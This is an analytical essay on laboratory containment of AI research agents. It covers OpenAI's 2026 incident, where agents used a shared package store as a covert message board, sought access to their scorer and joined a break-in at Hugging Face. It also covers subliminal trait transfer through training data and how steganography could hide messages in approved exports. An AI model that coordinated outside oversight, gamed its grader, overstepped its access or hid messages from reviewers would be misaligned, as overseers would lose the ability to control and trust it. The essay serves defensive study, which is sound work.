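The best-documented case comes from OpenAI, which gave each of its research agents a separate container and intended most of them to work without contact with one another. Some agents needed to install software, so OpenAI hosted its own package store, running on Artifactory, to keep them from contacting public sites directly. Many containers used the same login for the store, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. Deleting a container did not remove what its agent had saved there.

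On 12 May 2026, during a training run, an agent that couldn't open a file it needed left a note in the store to ask whether anyone else had a copy. The next day, other agents began to find such notes and add their own. The login that let them install packages also let them save files, so they didn't have to break into anything. By the end of the month they were using the store as a message board to share ways of reaching the internet.

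OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that unauthorised communication between agents often began when one agent saved a note outside its container as extra memory for its own task. Other agents found the note and realised they could use the same place to work together.

One OpenAI team noticed message-board activity in late May. On 27 June, security responders traced unusual network activity to agents that were using the store as a message board, but on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. On 4 July, the agents used the store so heavily that it became unavailable. OpenAI took it offline the next day, withdrew the shared login from new work and rebuilt the store, which also erased the notes. The leaders of that response did not yet know about the board or understand its significance. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July.

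By 8 July, agents had a new board in the rebuilt store. Two staff members from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later spent six days at OpenAI studying what followed. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of those agents took part in the break-in at Hugging Face.

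These counts are approximate. They come from one part of the store, which OpenAI estimated held at least 95% of the agents' unauthorised messages on that service. METR relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the messages.

Many of the 1,200 agents were running at the same time, so much of this traffic was live communication rather than persistence. But OpenAI launched more groups of agents on 10 and 11 July, and many of the new agents found the board that earlier agents had built. Although their own containers were new, they could read discoveries from runs that had started days before.

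Erasing the notes in early July didn't fix the underlying problem, because separate runs could still write to and read from the same service. After the break-in, OpenAI removed Artifactory from these research containers.

### Training as memory

The agents that built the July board couldn't have read the May notes in the store, because the rebuild had erased them. But OpenAI points out that these agents "had been trained during the window" in which the earlier board existed, so training may have carried some information across the clean-up.

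In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to make the actions in high-scoring attempts more likely. If an agent scores well after using other agents' notes, training can strengthen its tendency to look for notes. Deleting the notes later doesn't reverse that change, and the next run uses the changed model.

OpenAI found some evidence of this in its training records. In rare cases, agents had improvised ways to communicate during training, and training had then reinforced the behaviour. In one training run that contributed to the model behind most of the July activity, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed fairly constant, but more serious forms, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. OpenAI thinks this probably made the model more likely to come up with the idea of using the store as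 a message board.

A model trained while one board existed built another about a day after evaluations restarted, but this doesn't establish that the first board caused the second. Agents had invented the May board without an earlier one to learn from, so another shared store and more tasks they couldn't complete might have been enough to prompt the second. OpenAI also believes that the tendency began with approved training in which agents worked together through an official tool. That training would have taken place without any secret board. Comparing the model with a copy trained without access to the first board would help separate these explanations.

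If training did carry something over, it was probably a habit rather than a record of particular messages. METR quotes one agent's reasoning on finding the July board: "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". An agent that remembered the May board would presumably have been less surprised. Such a habit wouldn't give today's run yesterday's password, but it could make today's run more likely to search for anything yesterday's run had left.

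OpenAI treated the weights as a possible source of further trouble. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model, stopped work on models derived from it, and moved the weights into restricted storage. This kind of reset loses much more than rebuilding a package store does, because the developer also gives up the useful things the model has learned.

The example laboratory avoids this problem as long as the model's weights stay fixed. It would lose that protection if it trained the model on records of its own runs, or accepted a new version from a supplier that had done so.

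### Subliminal learning

Research on subliminal learning suggests that removing anything suspicious from the data before such training may not be enough to make it safe. Cloud and colleagues introduced the term in 2025 for cases in which one model passes a trait to another through data that appears unrelated to the trait.

van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, describe the original design and repeat part of it. The researchers first give a model, called the teacher, a trait, for example by instructing it to love owls. The teacher then produces unrelated material, such as lists of numbers, and a filter removes anything that refers to the trait. Next, the researchers train a second model, the student, on the remaining lists. The student starts from the same weights as the teacher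 but never sees the instruction about owls. A control student receives the same training on lists from a teacher without the trait. Finally, the researchers ask both students neutral questions, such as what their favourite animal is.

*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that in Cloud and colleagues' experiment, students of the owl-loving teacher chose owls 48 percentage points more often than the baseline. Teachers trained to behave in broadly harmful ways also passed on that behavior through numbers, even after the researchers removed numbers with negative associations.

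Van der Weijden and colleagues found an even larger effect with a politician. Their control student, a version of the Chinese model Qwen, named Donald Trump in about 0.06% of its answers, while a student trained on numbers from a Trump-favouring teacher named him in about 78%. Yet a simple classifier trained to distinguish one teacher's number lists from the control lists did barely better than chance.

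The effect also occurs in ordinary prose. Gisler and colleagues had a teacher model that preferred dolphins paraphrase sentences unrelated to animals. They kept only paraphrases that an AI judge rated as faithful and that contained no related keywords. Training on these raised the student's preference for dolphins by 19 percentage points. When the teacher instead paraphrased insults about dolphins, the preference still rose by 18 points, though a reviewer who checked only the meaning of those sentences would have expected it to fall. But the effect was strong for only two of the five animals tested, and one of the others showed no significant change.

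### Why shared starting weights matter

Some simple mathematics helps to explain how unrelated data can carry a trait. Suppose that teacher and student start from the same weights, and that giving the teacher its trait changes its weights by a small amount *d*. On any input, this changes the teacher's output by approximately *Jd*, where the matrix *J* describes how the output responds to each weight. Now train the student for one small step to bring its output closer to the teacher's. With squared error as the measure of difference, the student's weights change by

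s = ηJᵀJd,

where η is a positive number that sets the size of the step. The overlap between the student's change and the teacher's is

d · s = η|Jd|²,

which can't be negative. The student's weights therefore move partly in the same direction as the teacher's whenever their outputs differ, even if the input is a list of numbers. A student with different starting weights has a different *J*, so the guarantee disappears.

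This calculation describes a single small step. It doesn't show that the student will acquire the trait strongly enough to notice. Real training takes many steps and usually uses only the words sampled from the teacher.

Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models with different starting points, and *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that shared starting weights are required. More recent experiments show that they help greatly but aren't strictly necessary. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) tested small models with different starting weights, training data, sizes and designs. When teacher and student came from the same Pythia model, 97% of students had a stronger preference than any control student. Among those students, the median increase was 35 percentage points. When the starting weights and the order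 of the training data both differed, only 19% beat every control, with a median increase of 0.8 points.

Using a different model for the student would therefore reduce the risk but not remove it. But the laboratory's reset restores the same model every day, so if staff trained that model on its own exports, teacher and student would share the starting point that makes the effect strongest.

Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) that it depended on training a small add-on to the model, a common way to save money, and disappeared when they trained all of the weights. It also largely disappeared when the instructions at the start of a test differed from those used in training. But Tang and colleagues observed transfer when they trained all the weights of a small model. Van der Weijden and colleagues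 found a weaker effect in Google's Gemma than in Qwen, and almost none in the French model Ministral.

A student model that hardly changes after training doesn't prove that its training data is clean. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that two Llama students hardly changed, but the researchers could still approximately recover the teacher model's instructions from the data.

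### From preferences to an agent's behaviour

In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) tested a preference that is more harmful than a love of owls and closer to a research agent's work. They trained a teacher to prefer destructive actions, such as deleting a file instead of archiving it. The teacher then planned harmless tasks, and they discarded every plan that contained a word related to deletion. They trained students on the remaining plans, then gave the students ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file.

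The students chose a destructive action first in 35.5% of trials, compared with 1.2% for the original model. Part of the increase came from training on short plans of this kind, regardless of the teacher's habits, since a control student whose teacher had learned reversible actions chose a destructive action first in 6.9% of trials. In a more realistic test, where the agents could investigate before acting and their commands took effect, 33.9% of the students' attempts permanently destroyed something, compared with 11.2% for the control student and 6.4% for the original model.

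Three students trained in the same way chose destruction first in 8.8%, 37.8% and 59.8% of trials, so a laboratory that tested only the first student might have concluded that the problem was small.

Dang and colleagues also had an AI auditor read the filtered plans. It removed one plan out of 1,200, and the students' destructive tendency didn't fall. The researchers couldn't identify what carried the tendency. The filter may have left a pattern by removing more plans for some tasks than for others, which an auditor reading one plan at a time would miss. But the tendency also passed between larger models, where the filter kept most of the plans, so this can't be the whole explanation.

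The students were mostly Llama 3.1 models, in which Nief and colleagues had found no transfer of animal preferences. A model that does not pick up one trait may therefore still pick up another.

More complicated behaviour can pass between models too. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher model to count letters, then trained a student model on its answers to unrelated questions. The student's counting accuracy rose from 27.3% to 59.8%, compared with 95.2% for the teacher. In another experiment, students trained on number lists from a teacher that cheated at chess tried to hack the game in 58.3% of attempts, compared with 10.9% for the original model. The chess students also learned from the probabilities the teacher gave to other possible words, which an ordinary text export doesn't contain. When the researchers tried to pass on an arbitrary mathematical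 rule, students that saw only the teacher's text learned the format of the answers but not the rule.

### When exports return

An export that goes back into the laboratory as training data can carry information from one run to later ones, even if staff erase the machine perfectly each time. The run influences the export, training on the export changes the model's weights, and every later run uses those weights.

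The 100-kilobyte daily limit gives little protection here because the experiments needed so little data. Dang and colleagues' filtered training sets averaged about 1,600 words, roughly a tenth of one day's export. Van der Weijden and colleagues used 10,000 lists of up to ten short numbers, which would fit in about 500 kilobytes at most, or five days' exports.

A reviewer who approves an export for release has decided that outsiders may read it, but not whether it is safe to train the next model on it. The safety of training on it may depend on statistical patterns that no reader would notice.

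Exported information can also return without the laboratory deciding to bring it back. Once staff publish a report, another organisation may collect it from the web and use it to train a model that the laboratory later buys. Something similar seems to have happened at Anthropic. In its 2025 description of Claude Opus 4, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, the company reports that an early version sometimes adopted the persona of a deceptive AI from Anthropic's own published research. Anthropic thought this was probably because the model had trained on transcripts released with that research. This wasn't subliminal learning, because the transcripts described the deception openly.

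Developers also deliberately train models on other models' output. METR did not examine whether the model behind most of OpenAI's July incident would eventually have produced training data for other models. If it had, OpenAI would have had to lock away the model's weights and also find every model trained on its output.

These experiments passed on preferences, habits and skills, not particular files or passwords, so subliminal learning is a poor way for one run to send a precise message to the next. It is also unnecessary for that purpose if staff put the run's report in the library, since the next run can read it there. Subliminal learning is more worrying as an accident, because it can happen without anyone planning it.

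### Giving each run clean inputs

The most direct protection against another message board is to give each run its own copy of every service it uses and delete the copy afterwards. The example laboratory could put the approved software packages on the server's disk, where the reset would erase any changes. A company with thousands of simultaneous runs would need more storage and staff time to do the same. It could reduce both by letting all runs read from one fixed collection, saving each run's changes separately and deleting them when the run ends.

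Shared inputs should be read-only, but file permissions alone may not achieve this. Some package stores fetch and save whatever a program requests, so even a read request can change the store's contents. Staff should therefore fill the store in advance and turn off automatic fetching. An agent that needs a missing package then has to work without it or wait until the next run. Staff can detect changes by comparing a hash of the store's contents with a saved value before each start.

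Logs need different treatment because deleting them would destroy evidence. The laboratory can send them to a separate computer that the agent can't read from or control. Staff can then investigate a failed run without giving its records to the next agent. But this also prevents a new agent from diagnosing its predecessor's mistakes, which might be one of its more useful tasks.

Saved notes and unfinished code are the hardest to give up, because a month-long project is difficult to complete in 24-hour runs if every agent starts from nothing. Staff could give each new agent only the parts they have checked, such as test results or a short program, and rewrite any explanation in their own words. This would remove most opportunities for one agent to leave instructions for another, although a misleading result could still influence what staff choose to pass on. It would also take up researchers'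 time every day.

The marker test for a machine reset can also find forgotten connections if a test agent leaves markers everywhere it can write and staff search for them from a new run. Such a search would have revealed that OpenAI's containers shared a package store. The test can't detect a habit stored in the model's weights.

Keeping the weights fixed prevents the laboratory's own runs from changing the model, but it also means the model can't learn from its successes or mistakes. Staff can store the weights where the agent has no permission to alter them and check their hash at each start. If the laboratory needs a better model, it can take an earlier version that has never trained on the agent's work and train it on data from elsewhere. It would still have to trust the supplier's account of where the original training data came from.

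The safest rule for exports is not to train on them. If the laboratory can't accept that, it should record which model and run produced each file, so that it can remove the material and retrain if it later finds a problem. Training a model from a different family would probably weaken any subliminal effect, but Dang and colleagues still found some transfer from Llama to Qwen. Shuffling the data isn't reliable either. Tang and colleagues replaced a teacher's numbers with random ones that appeared equally often, and in some Pythia models this preserved as much as 92% of the effect.

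OpenAI's response to the July incident includes stricter filtering of AI-generated training data and more safety tests for models that act as teachers. The tests look more promising than the filtering because they can reveal unwanted behaviour before it reaches the data. Dang and colleagues also recommend testing both teacher and student on ambiguous tasks. But such tests can find only the kinds of behaviour someone thinks to look for.

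*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) offers a possible way around this difficulty. The researchers compare the weight changes from training on several datasets produced by the same teacher. Changes related to each task vary, while a hidden trait pushes the weights in a consistent direction, which the researchers can then examine or remove. Their method recovered and suppressed animal preferences without knowing in advance which animal to look for, and had almost no effect on the students' other work. It assumes that teacher and student began with the same weights, as they would in the example laboratory. However, an animal preference is a much simpler target than a habit of leaving notes for later runs.

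## Whether a reset agent has a reason to leave anything behind

An agent that can leave information for a later run may have no reason to. After a reset, it can't benefit from anything it left, and its score doesn't depend on how well the next run does.

A simple inequality sets out what would have to be true for a note to be worth leaving. Let *c* be what writing the note costs the agent's present task, *g* what the note contributes to that task, and *L* how much it helps later runs. Let *w* be the weight that the agent gives to those later runs. The agent gains by leaving the note only if

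g + wL > c.

The case that resets remove the motive amounts to saying that *g* and *w* are both zero.

### The sealed-room argument

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) develops a careful version of this case. It responds to a long-standing worry that a very capable reinforcement learning agent could get the most reward by seizing control of the reward's source and disabling anyone who might interfere.

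The theoretical agent BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types back a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. An episode is a fixed number of these exchanges. If the operator opens the door early, the episode ends and the remaining exchanges earn nothing.

BoMAI chooses its actions to maximise its expected reward for the current episode only. It can't affect the outside world until the operator leaves, and by then it has received all the reward it is trying to maximise. Gaining power outside the room therefore doesn't increase its reward, and neither does leaving a note that no one could read until the episode was over.

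However, BoMAI keeps a full record of past episodes and learns from it, and only its goal starts afresh each episode. A laboratory's reset instead erases the agent's memory and leaves its goals as training made them. If an agent cared about later runs, a daily reset would give it more reason to leave them notes.

### What the proof assumes

Cohen and colleagues point out a gap in the simple argument. When the door opens, the rewards are values stored in the computer's memory. BoMAI might come to believe that these stored values are what count, and that it could trick the operator into having them changed later. If no one has ever tampered with the memory, BoMAI's experience can't show whether this belief is wrong.

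The proposed solution makes the agent favour models of the world that need little memory to predict what happens during an episode. A model that treats the outside world as frozen until the door opens should need less memory than one that tracks changes there. A model that needs ℓ units of memory gets an initial weight proportional to β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1, so a smaller β penalises memory use more heavily.

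The safety proof depends on two main assumptions. One is that the correct model of the world is among those BoMAI considers. To ensure this, BoMAI has to consider so many models that no real computer could run it. The other is that any sufficiently accurate model in which influencing the outside world could increase BoMAI's reward needs more memory than the correct model.

Under these assumptions, the researchers prove that BoMAI will probably reach a point after which it always plans with a model that gives it no reason to influence the outside world. They can bring that probability as close to 1 as they like by making β small enough. But the theorem doesn't show how many episodes this takes, and they give only informal arguments about how BoMAI would behave before then. Their evidence for the memory assumption is a comparison of programs for ten simulated tasks, and they call it preliminary.

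The room also has to be far better sealed than an ordinary air-gapped laboratory. In the design, the operator sits in a glass box surrounded by two near-vacuums, two concrete boxes and a Faraday cage.

Even if the setup works as intended, the proof shows only that BoMAI is indifferent to the outside world. When two plans have the same expected reward, BoMAI chooses between them arbitrarily. If leaving a file behind doesn't lower its expected reward, it may well leave one. The argument therefore supports limiting what an agent is rewarded for, but it doesn't make the reset unnecessary.

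### Notes that help with the present task

In OpenAI's 2026 incident, *g* was clearly not zero, because an agent could post a question in the shared package store and get an answer before its own run ended. METR found that the agent behind July's main message board posted its first request for ideas after concluding that its task was impossible. An agent that cared only about its own score could have posted the same request.

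OpenAI describes the agents' actions as a by-product of trying to solve the evaluations, and its figures on task difficulty support this. The 198 tasks (out of 898) that no model had ever solved made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore more than 40 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

METR also looked at why 100 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face during the busiest hour for new participants. An AI classifier could assign each agent more than one reason. It found that 97 wanted access to the scorer, the program that graded their work, or information about it. It found that 89 wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts, and 66 wanted credentials or computing resources that agents could share. Only 21 mentioned helping other agents or the group. METR did not check the classifications in detail, and the figures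 are about joining an attack, so they are only indirect evidence of why agents left notes.

Some agents tried to preserve information through a reset. Their containers sometimes reset while they were still working, which returned an agent's memory to an earlier state but left the message board untouched. METR reports that agents seem to have started backing up their notes on the board for this reason. An agent can have reason to do this just to finish its current task, even if it has no longer-term goal.

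### Helping other agents at a cost

Other behaviour is harder to explain by an agent's interest in its own task. Between 7 and 13 July, agents posted about 37,000 messages that shared information or ideas, compared with about 19,000 that asked for something. METR found that agents usually shared discoveries with no clear benefit to their own tasks, and it did not notice agents using others' work while contributing nothing.

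Some agents also passed on their work near the end of their runs. The agent that started the main board sent its findings to a newcomer that had the same task and a much larger budget. This handoff is close to what a reset is meant to prevent, although the two runs overlapped.

METR describes "self-risking experiments", in which agents risked failing their own tasks to produce information for other agents. One agent tested whether it could trigger a container reset, and its run ended right after the test. Others set up automatic messages to tell the board about the scorer after their own runs ended. One of these agents did so even after reasoning that the "board helps others but we don't need".

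This suggests that *w* was above zero for some agents, though not necessarily large. Many volunteers had little budget left or thought they had already disqualified themselves, so they had little to lose by taking part. One volunteer that still had a very large budget reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." But the agent that first proposed the automatic messages deleted its own version minutes before it finished, because it thought the risk to its task was too high.

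Some volunteers may also have been following orders. Agents pressured one another to keep their promises, and one volunteer reasoned that it "should obey collective". OpenAI's approved training in teamwork could also have produced agents that, unlike BoMAI, give some weight to other runs.

### How far the evidence on motives can be trusted

METR had unusually good access for an outside investigator. OpenAI gave it about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. METR also questioned nine OpenAI researchers. It took no payment, but it used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where noted.

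The team could not query the main model, and the investigation did not cover how training had produced the behaviour. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident, did most of the analysis. METR found that Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading, which may have made the agents' motives look better than they were. METR also couldn't rule out that Sol had been deliberately misleading.

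Even an accurate reading of a chain of thought may not reveal a model's real motive. In July 2026 Anthropic reported on four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real systems during security tests, apparently because they thought they were in a simulation. In September it concluded that it should not have based such strong claims on the models' own statements. When it made it clearer to Claude Mythos 5 that the environment was real, the model acted much as before and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The OpenAI agents' talk of peers and sacrifice may likewise be an unreliable account of why they acted.

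### Is there evidence of a hidden plan?

An agent trying to pass information to later runs against its developers' wishes would have a reason to hide it. Anthropic reported in May 2025 that outside testers had seen an early version of Claude Opus 4 leave hidden notes for later instances of itself to undermine its developers' intentions. However, in most of their assessments the testers had told the model to pursue a goal "at any cost", and its attempts would probably have failed.

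The 2026 incidents provide much less evidence of this. METR found that OpenAI's agents often tried to mislead the automated scorer, but that reasoning about how to avoid detection by people was rare and weak. It also found that between three and six agents considered reporting the misconduct, but none did. Some reasoned that reporting wasn't their task and others saw no easy way to do it, so their failure to report doesn't show that they were hiding a plan.

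In its September assessment of four incidents, Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence, no coordination between agents and no goals beyond the assigned task. It also searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and found no other cases as severe. However, Anthropic was judging its own models, and METR had not yet carried out the independent investigation the two had agreed on.

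The findings are reassuring about concealment but are weak evidence about resets. In each run, one Claude instance worked alone on a security exercise, so the lack of coordination is unsurprising. None of the incidents shows what an agent does when it expects a reset and has somewhere to leave a message.

### Persistence without a plan

The evidence supports the limited conclusion that information can persist through ordinary task-solving, without any plan by the agent to survive resets. One of OpenAI's early cases may have been an accident. On 8 May, an agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet but couldn't open the online files it referred to. The agent tried to reach the internet through the package store and failed, but the attempt left a file there. OpenAI gives no indication that the agent meant the file for anyone.

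The later agent doesn't need an unusual motive either, since it can improve its own score by reading a useful file it finds, regardless of why the file is there. The sealed-room argument is about an agent's reasons for leaving information, so it doesn't rule out a later agent using what it finds.

In the example laboratory, only one agent works at a time, so no other agent could answer a note before the run ended. The agent therefore lacks the most obvious reason OpenAI's agents had for posting their requests. But it could still have a reason to leave notes if staff divided a month-long project into 24-hour runs and told the agent. Its task would then continue after each reset, and notes would be a sensible way to carry work forward. Staff can avoid this by giving each run a task that the agent can finish. If that isn't possible, passing checked results to the next run would give the agent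 less reason to save notes elsewhere.

Impossible tasks also matter because they accounted for so much of the activity on OpenAI's board. Staff can test whether a task is possible before assigning it, but research often involves questions that no one has answered. They can also give the agent credit for a well-supported report that it could not complete the task. A stuck agent would then have less to gain from searching the machine for another way to succeed.

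## How much information approved research outputs can carry

Even an agent with no goals involving later runs has to hand over its results, which staff carry out of the sandbox for others to read. A laboratory can remove a speaker or unplug a video cable without losing anything it needs, but if it blocked exports, no one could use the research.

Lampson called outputs of this kind, including the service's bill, "legitimate channels". Shmatikov, in *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*, describes them as a program's declared outputs. A laboratory can't close these channels, so it needs to know how much information could pass through them.

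### The upper limit

The contents of an export can tell a reader only which of the possible exports the agent chose. If there are *N* possibilities, the choice can stand for at most *N* different messages, so it carries at most

log₂ N bits.

This limit holds however capable the agent is and whatever code or encryption it uses. Staff can calculate it without knowing the agent's intentions.

In the example laboratory, the agent can export any file of up to 100 kilobytes per run. A file of that size contains 800,000 bits, each of which can be 0 or 1, so there are 2^800,000 such files and the limit is 800,000 bits per run. Including shorter files adds less than a hundredth of a bit. The limits for separate runs add up, because if one run allows *N* possible files, two runs allow *N* × *N* combinations, and log₂(*N* × *N*) = 2 log₂ *N*. Over 365 daily runs, the total is 292 million bits, or 36.5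 megabytes.

If staff instead write 16 answers in advance and let the agent choose only one, the limit falls to 4 bits per run, or 1,460 bits a year. The table compares several kinds of export and shows how many runs each would need to leak a 256-bit cryptographic key.

| What the agent can export | Possibilities | Most bits per run | Most bits in 365 runs | Runs needed for a 256-bit key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
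| Any file up to 100 kilobytes | About 2^800,000 | 800,000 | 292 million | 1 |
| A six-digit number | 1,000,000 | 19.9 | 7,275 | 13 |
| One of 1,024 answers | 1,024 | 10 | 3,650 | 26 |
| One of 16 answers | 16 | 4 | 1,460 | 64 |
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 | 365 | 256 |

Replacing the file with 16 fixed answers cuts the limit by a factor of 200,000 but rules out most research. With four bits, the agent can tell staff which of 16 materials to test next, but it can't describe a new material or explain why that material should work.

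Staff also have to count every choice the agent has. If it can decline to answer, there are 17 possibilities instead of 16, and the limit rises from 4 bits to 4.09.

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) propose limiting an Oracle, an AI that can act only by answering questions, to a fixed list of answers that its operators consider safe. They warn that answers that are safe separately may be dangerous together. In their example, the operators are confident that any 5-bit message is safe, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, which takes 10 bits. They could ask one Oracle for the first five bits and another for the rest, but the two might cooperate on a dangerous 10-bit message. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider splitting the answer this way safe only if the operators can check and reward the first part before they ask for the second.

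Daily exports can add up in the same way. A complete reset makes it harder for agents to spread a message over many runs, unless staff put old exports in the library, where later agents can read them.

### Why a useful report has less room

An export could carry the full 800,000 bits only if every possible file were equally likely. Nearly all of those files are gibberish, which staff would reject. The average amount of information in an export is its entropy, H(X), which is related to the upper limit by

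H(X) = log₂ N − D(P_X‖P_U).

P_X gives the probability of each export, while P_U assigns all *N* the same probability. D is the relative entropy, which measures how much these two sets of probabilities differ. It is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise, so more predictable exports carry less information.

English is very predictable. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated that each printed letter carries about 1 bit of information, though a computer normally uses 8 bits to store it. Zhong, Sivan and colleagues (2026) cite this estimate in *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* and check it with a language model, which assigns a probability to each possible next token. Across 925 Reddit stories, the average was about 3.7 bits per token. A token is roughly three or four letters long, so this agrees well with Shannon's estimate.

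At 1 bit per letter, 100 kilobytes of plain English carries about 100,000 bits, an eighth of the upper limit. The true figure for a long report may be lower. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) found that web pages and Wikipedia articles became slowly more predictable as the models read more of the preceding text. The trend was still continuing at around 10,000 characters, a tenth of the example report's length. Poetry was less predictable and seemed to level off. A report full of surprising results might also be less predictable than the average web page, and so carry more information per letter.

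Much of this information is the research itself. Let *R* be the report and *F* its findings. If anyone who reads the report can work out the findings, then

H(R) = H(F) + H(R | F),

where H(R | F) is the freedom that remains in the wording and layout once the findings are fixed. An agent that reports its findings accurately can hide a message only in that remaining part. Suppose that the findings account for 40,000 of the 100,000 bits. The other 60,000 bits could hold at most 7.5 kilobytes of hidden data. That is less than a tenth of the file's size but still enough for 234 cryptographic keys.

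The agent could hide more data in a report by inventing some of the findings. *Capacity of Steganographic Channels* (2008) shows that, in theory, a hidden message can be as large as the entropy of the ordinary content, even under a strict definition of perfect hiding. The report would then look normal but be useless as research, because the message would determine everything in it, including the results. Staff who repeat some of the experiments would therefore limit how much data the agent could hide, as well as catch mistakes.

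These estimates apply to prose. Experimental measurements are usually much harder to predict than English, and encrypted or compressed files can carry close to 8 bits per byte because they look almost random. A laboratory that routinely approves such files loses most of the protection that plain English provides.

### Messages that a reviewer can't see

A reviewer stands between the agent and the outside reader, much like the warden in the prisoners' problem, which Gustavus Simmons introduced in 1983. Two accomplices in separate cells want to plan an escape, and the warden's couriers carry all their messages. The warden allows only messages that he can read in full and that seem innocent. He permits the exchange because he hopes to trick one prisoner with a forged message. The prisoners expect this, so they insist that each message include data proving who wrote it.

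Simmons found that this proof of authorship could also hide a message. His later paper, *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, describes how the prisoners could give up some of the bits meant for proving authorship and use them to carry hidden data, without changing the visible message. Under reasonable conditions, detecting this could be as hard as breaking the underlying cipher. An agent that signs its own exports would have a similar opportunity. Staff can remove it by signing the files themselves after approving them.

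Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, turned the warden's task into a statistical test. The warden sees a message and has to decide whether it is ordinary content or carries something hidden. Let P_C be the probabilities of ordinary messages and P_S those of messages with hidden content. Cachin measures how well the hiding works by the relative entropy between them,

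D(P_C‖P_S) = Σ P_C(x) log₂ [P_C(x) / P_S(x)],

where the sum covers every possible message *x*. If the value is zero, the two kinds of message have exactly the same probabilities, and the warden can do no better than guess. Cachin calls this perfect security. If the value is at most ε, and the warden never accuses an innocent prisoner, the chance of missing a hidden message is at least 2^(−ε).

Suppose that a harmless stylistic feature appears in half of all ordinary exports and in 60% of those with a hidden message, and that the two groups don't differ in any other way. The relative entropy is about 0.029 bits. A reviewer who never raises a false alarm would miss at least 98% of the hidden messages.

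A clean review would therefore be very weak evidence that there is no hidden message, even if the reviewer carefully read and understood every word. Staff who put the chance of a hidden message at 10% before the review should still put it at about 9.8% afterwards.

A reviewer is more likely to detect hidden messages by checking many exports together. If all 365 exports in a year carried messages, a reviewer who looked for this one feature and accepted a 5% risk of a false alarm would miss the pattern only about 1% of the time. A sender can reduce the risk of detection by hiding less in each export. *Information-Theoretic Limits for Steganography in Multimedia* (2021) describes a "square root law", under which four times as much content can hold only twice as many hidden bits at the same risk of detection. By that rule, the 365 exports together could hide only about 19 times as much as one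 export at the same risk.

However, the law may not protect a laboratory. According to *Reliable Deniable Communication* (2013), it doesn't hold in every model, and in some the amount of information that can be hidden grows in direct proportion to the amount of content. Researchers disagree about which hiding methods are realistic. An agent that writes the whole export may have an advantage over someone who alters an existing photograph, because it can choose ordinary-looking content from the start.

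### What the theory assumes

Cachin assumes that the sender and receiver share a secret key and that the warden knows everything else about their method. A research agent acting alone shares no such key with anyone outside. But according to *Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* (2008), hiding a message doesn't require a key if the hidden data already looks like random noise. The receiver still has to know that there is a message and how to extract it.

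Someone who had tampered with the model beforehand could know both. Another copy of the same model might also detect something in the text that a person would miss. If the laboratory uses a publicly available model, copies outside may read the laboratory's published reports. A model that exists only inside the air gap poses less risk.

The theory also assumes that everyone knows the probability of each ordinary message. Cachin accepts that this is unrealistic for many uses. He gives the example of a one-time pad, which encrypts a message so that it looks like random bits. The message would be perfectly hidden if prisoners ordinarily exchanged random bits, but no real warden would allow that. He also describes a method that does not need these probabilities in advance, but it assumes that the content consists of independent repetitions of the same experiment, whereas sentences in a research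 report depend heavily on one another.

An even more basic difficulty in reviewing AI-written text is establishing what clean text looks like. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers need examples they know are clean to learn what a model's clean reasoning looks like, but they can't identify those examples without already knowing what clean reasoning looks like. Normal reasoning also varies between models. Research exports have the same problem, and each one may be about a different subject. The reviewer in the style example knew which feature to count and that it appeared in exactly half of ordinary exports, but a real reviewer would know neither.

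Odd wording is a poor test for hidden messages. Anwar and colleagues note that such messages can look entirely normal, and that strange text can be a harmless result of training. They suggest comparing how much the text helps different readers. Suppose an export raises the success rate of another copy of the agent on some task by 30 percentage points, but raises that of a trusted model of similar ability by only 5. The 25-point difference suggests that the copy can use something in the text that the trusted model can't.

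This test could reveal a message even when the text is statistically indistinguishable from ordinary writing. But staff need access to the intended reader and must choose a task that the message would help with. They can test a copy of their own model, but not an unknown outsider. A difference might also arise because a model performs better with text in its own style.

Anwar and colleagues cite studies from 2025 as early signs that language models can hide messages in text. *Despite Instructions* (Dineen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) found that some recent models could reliably pass confidential information to another model in messages that a monitor had approved.

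### Release time and length

A reader can also learn something from when an export appears and how long it is. Timing channels between programs on shared hardware need a receiver that can measure tiny delays, but anyone can note when a laboratory publishes a report. Lampson recognised in 1973 that a service can similarly send information to its owner by using more or less computer time, if the owner pays for that time.

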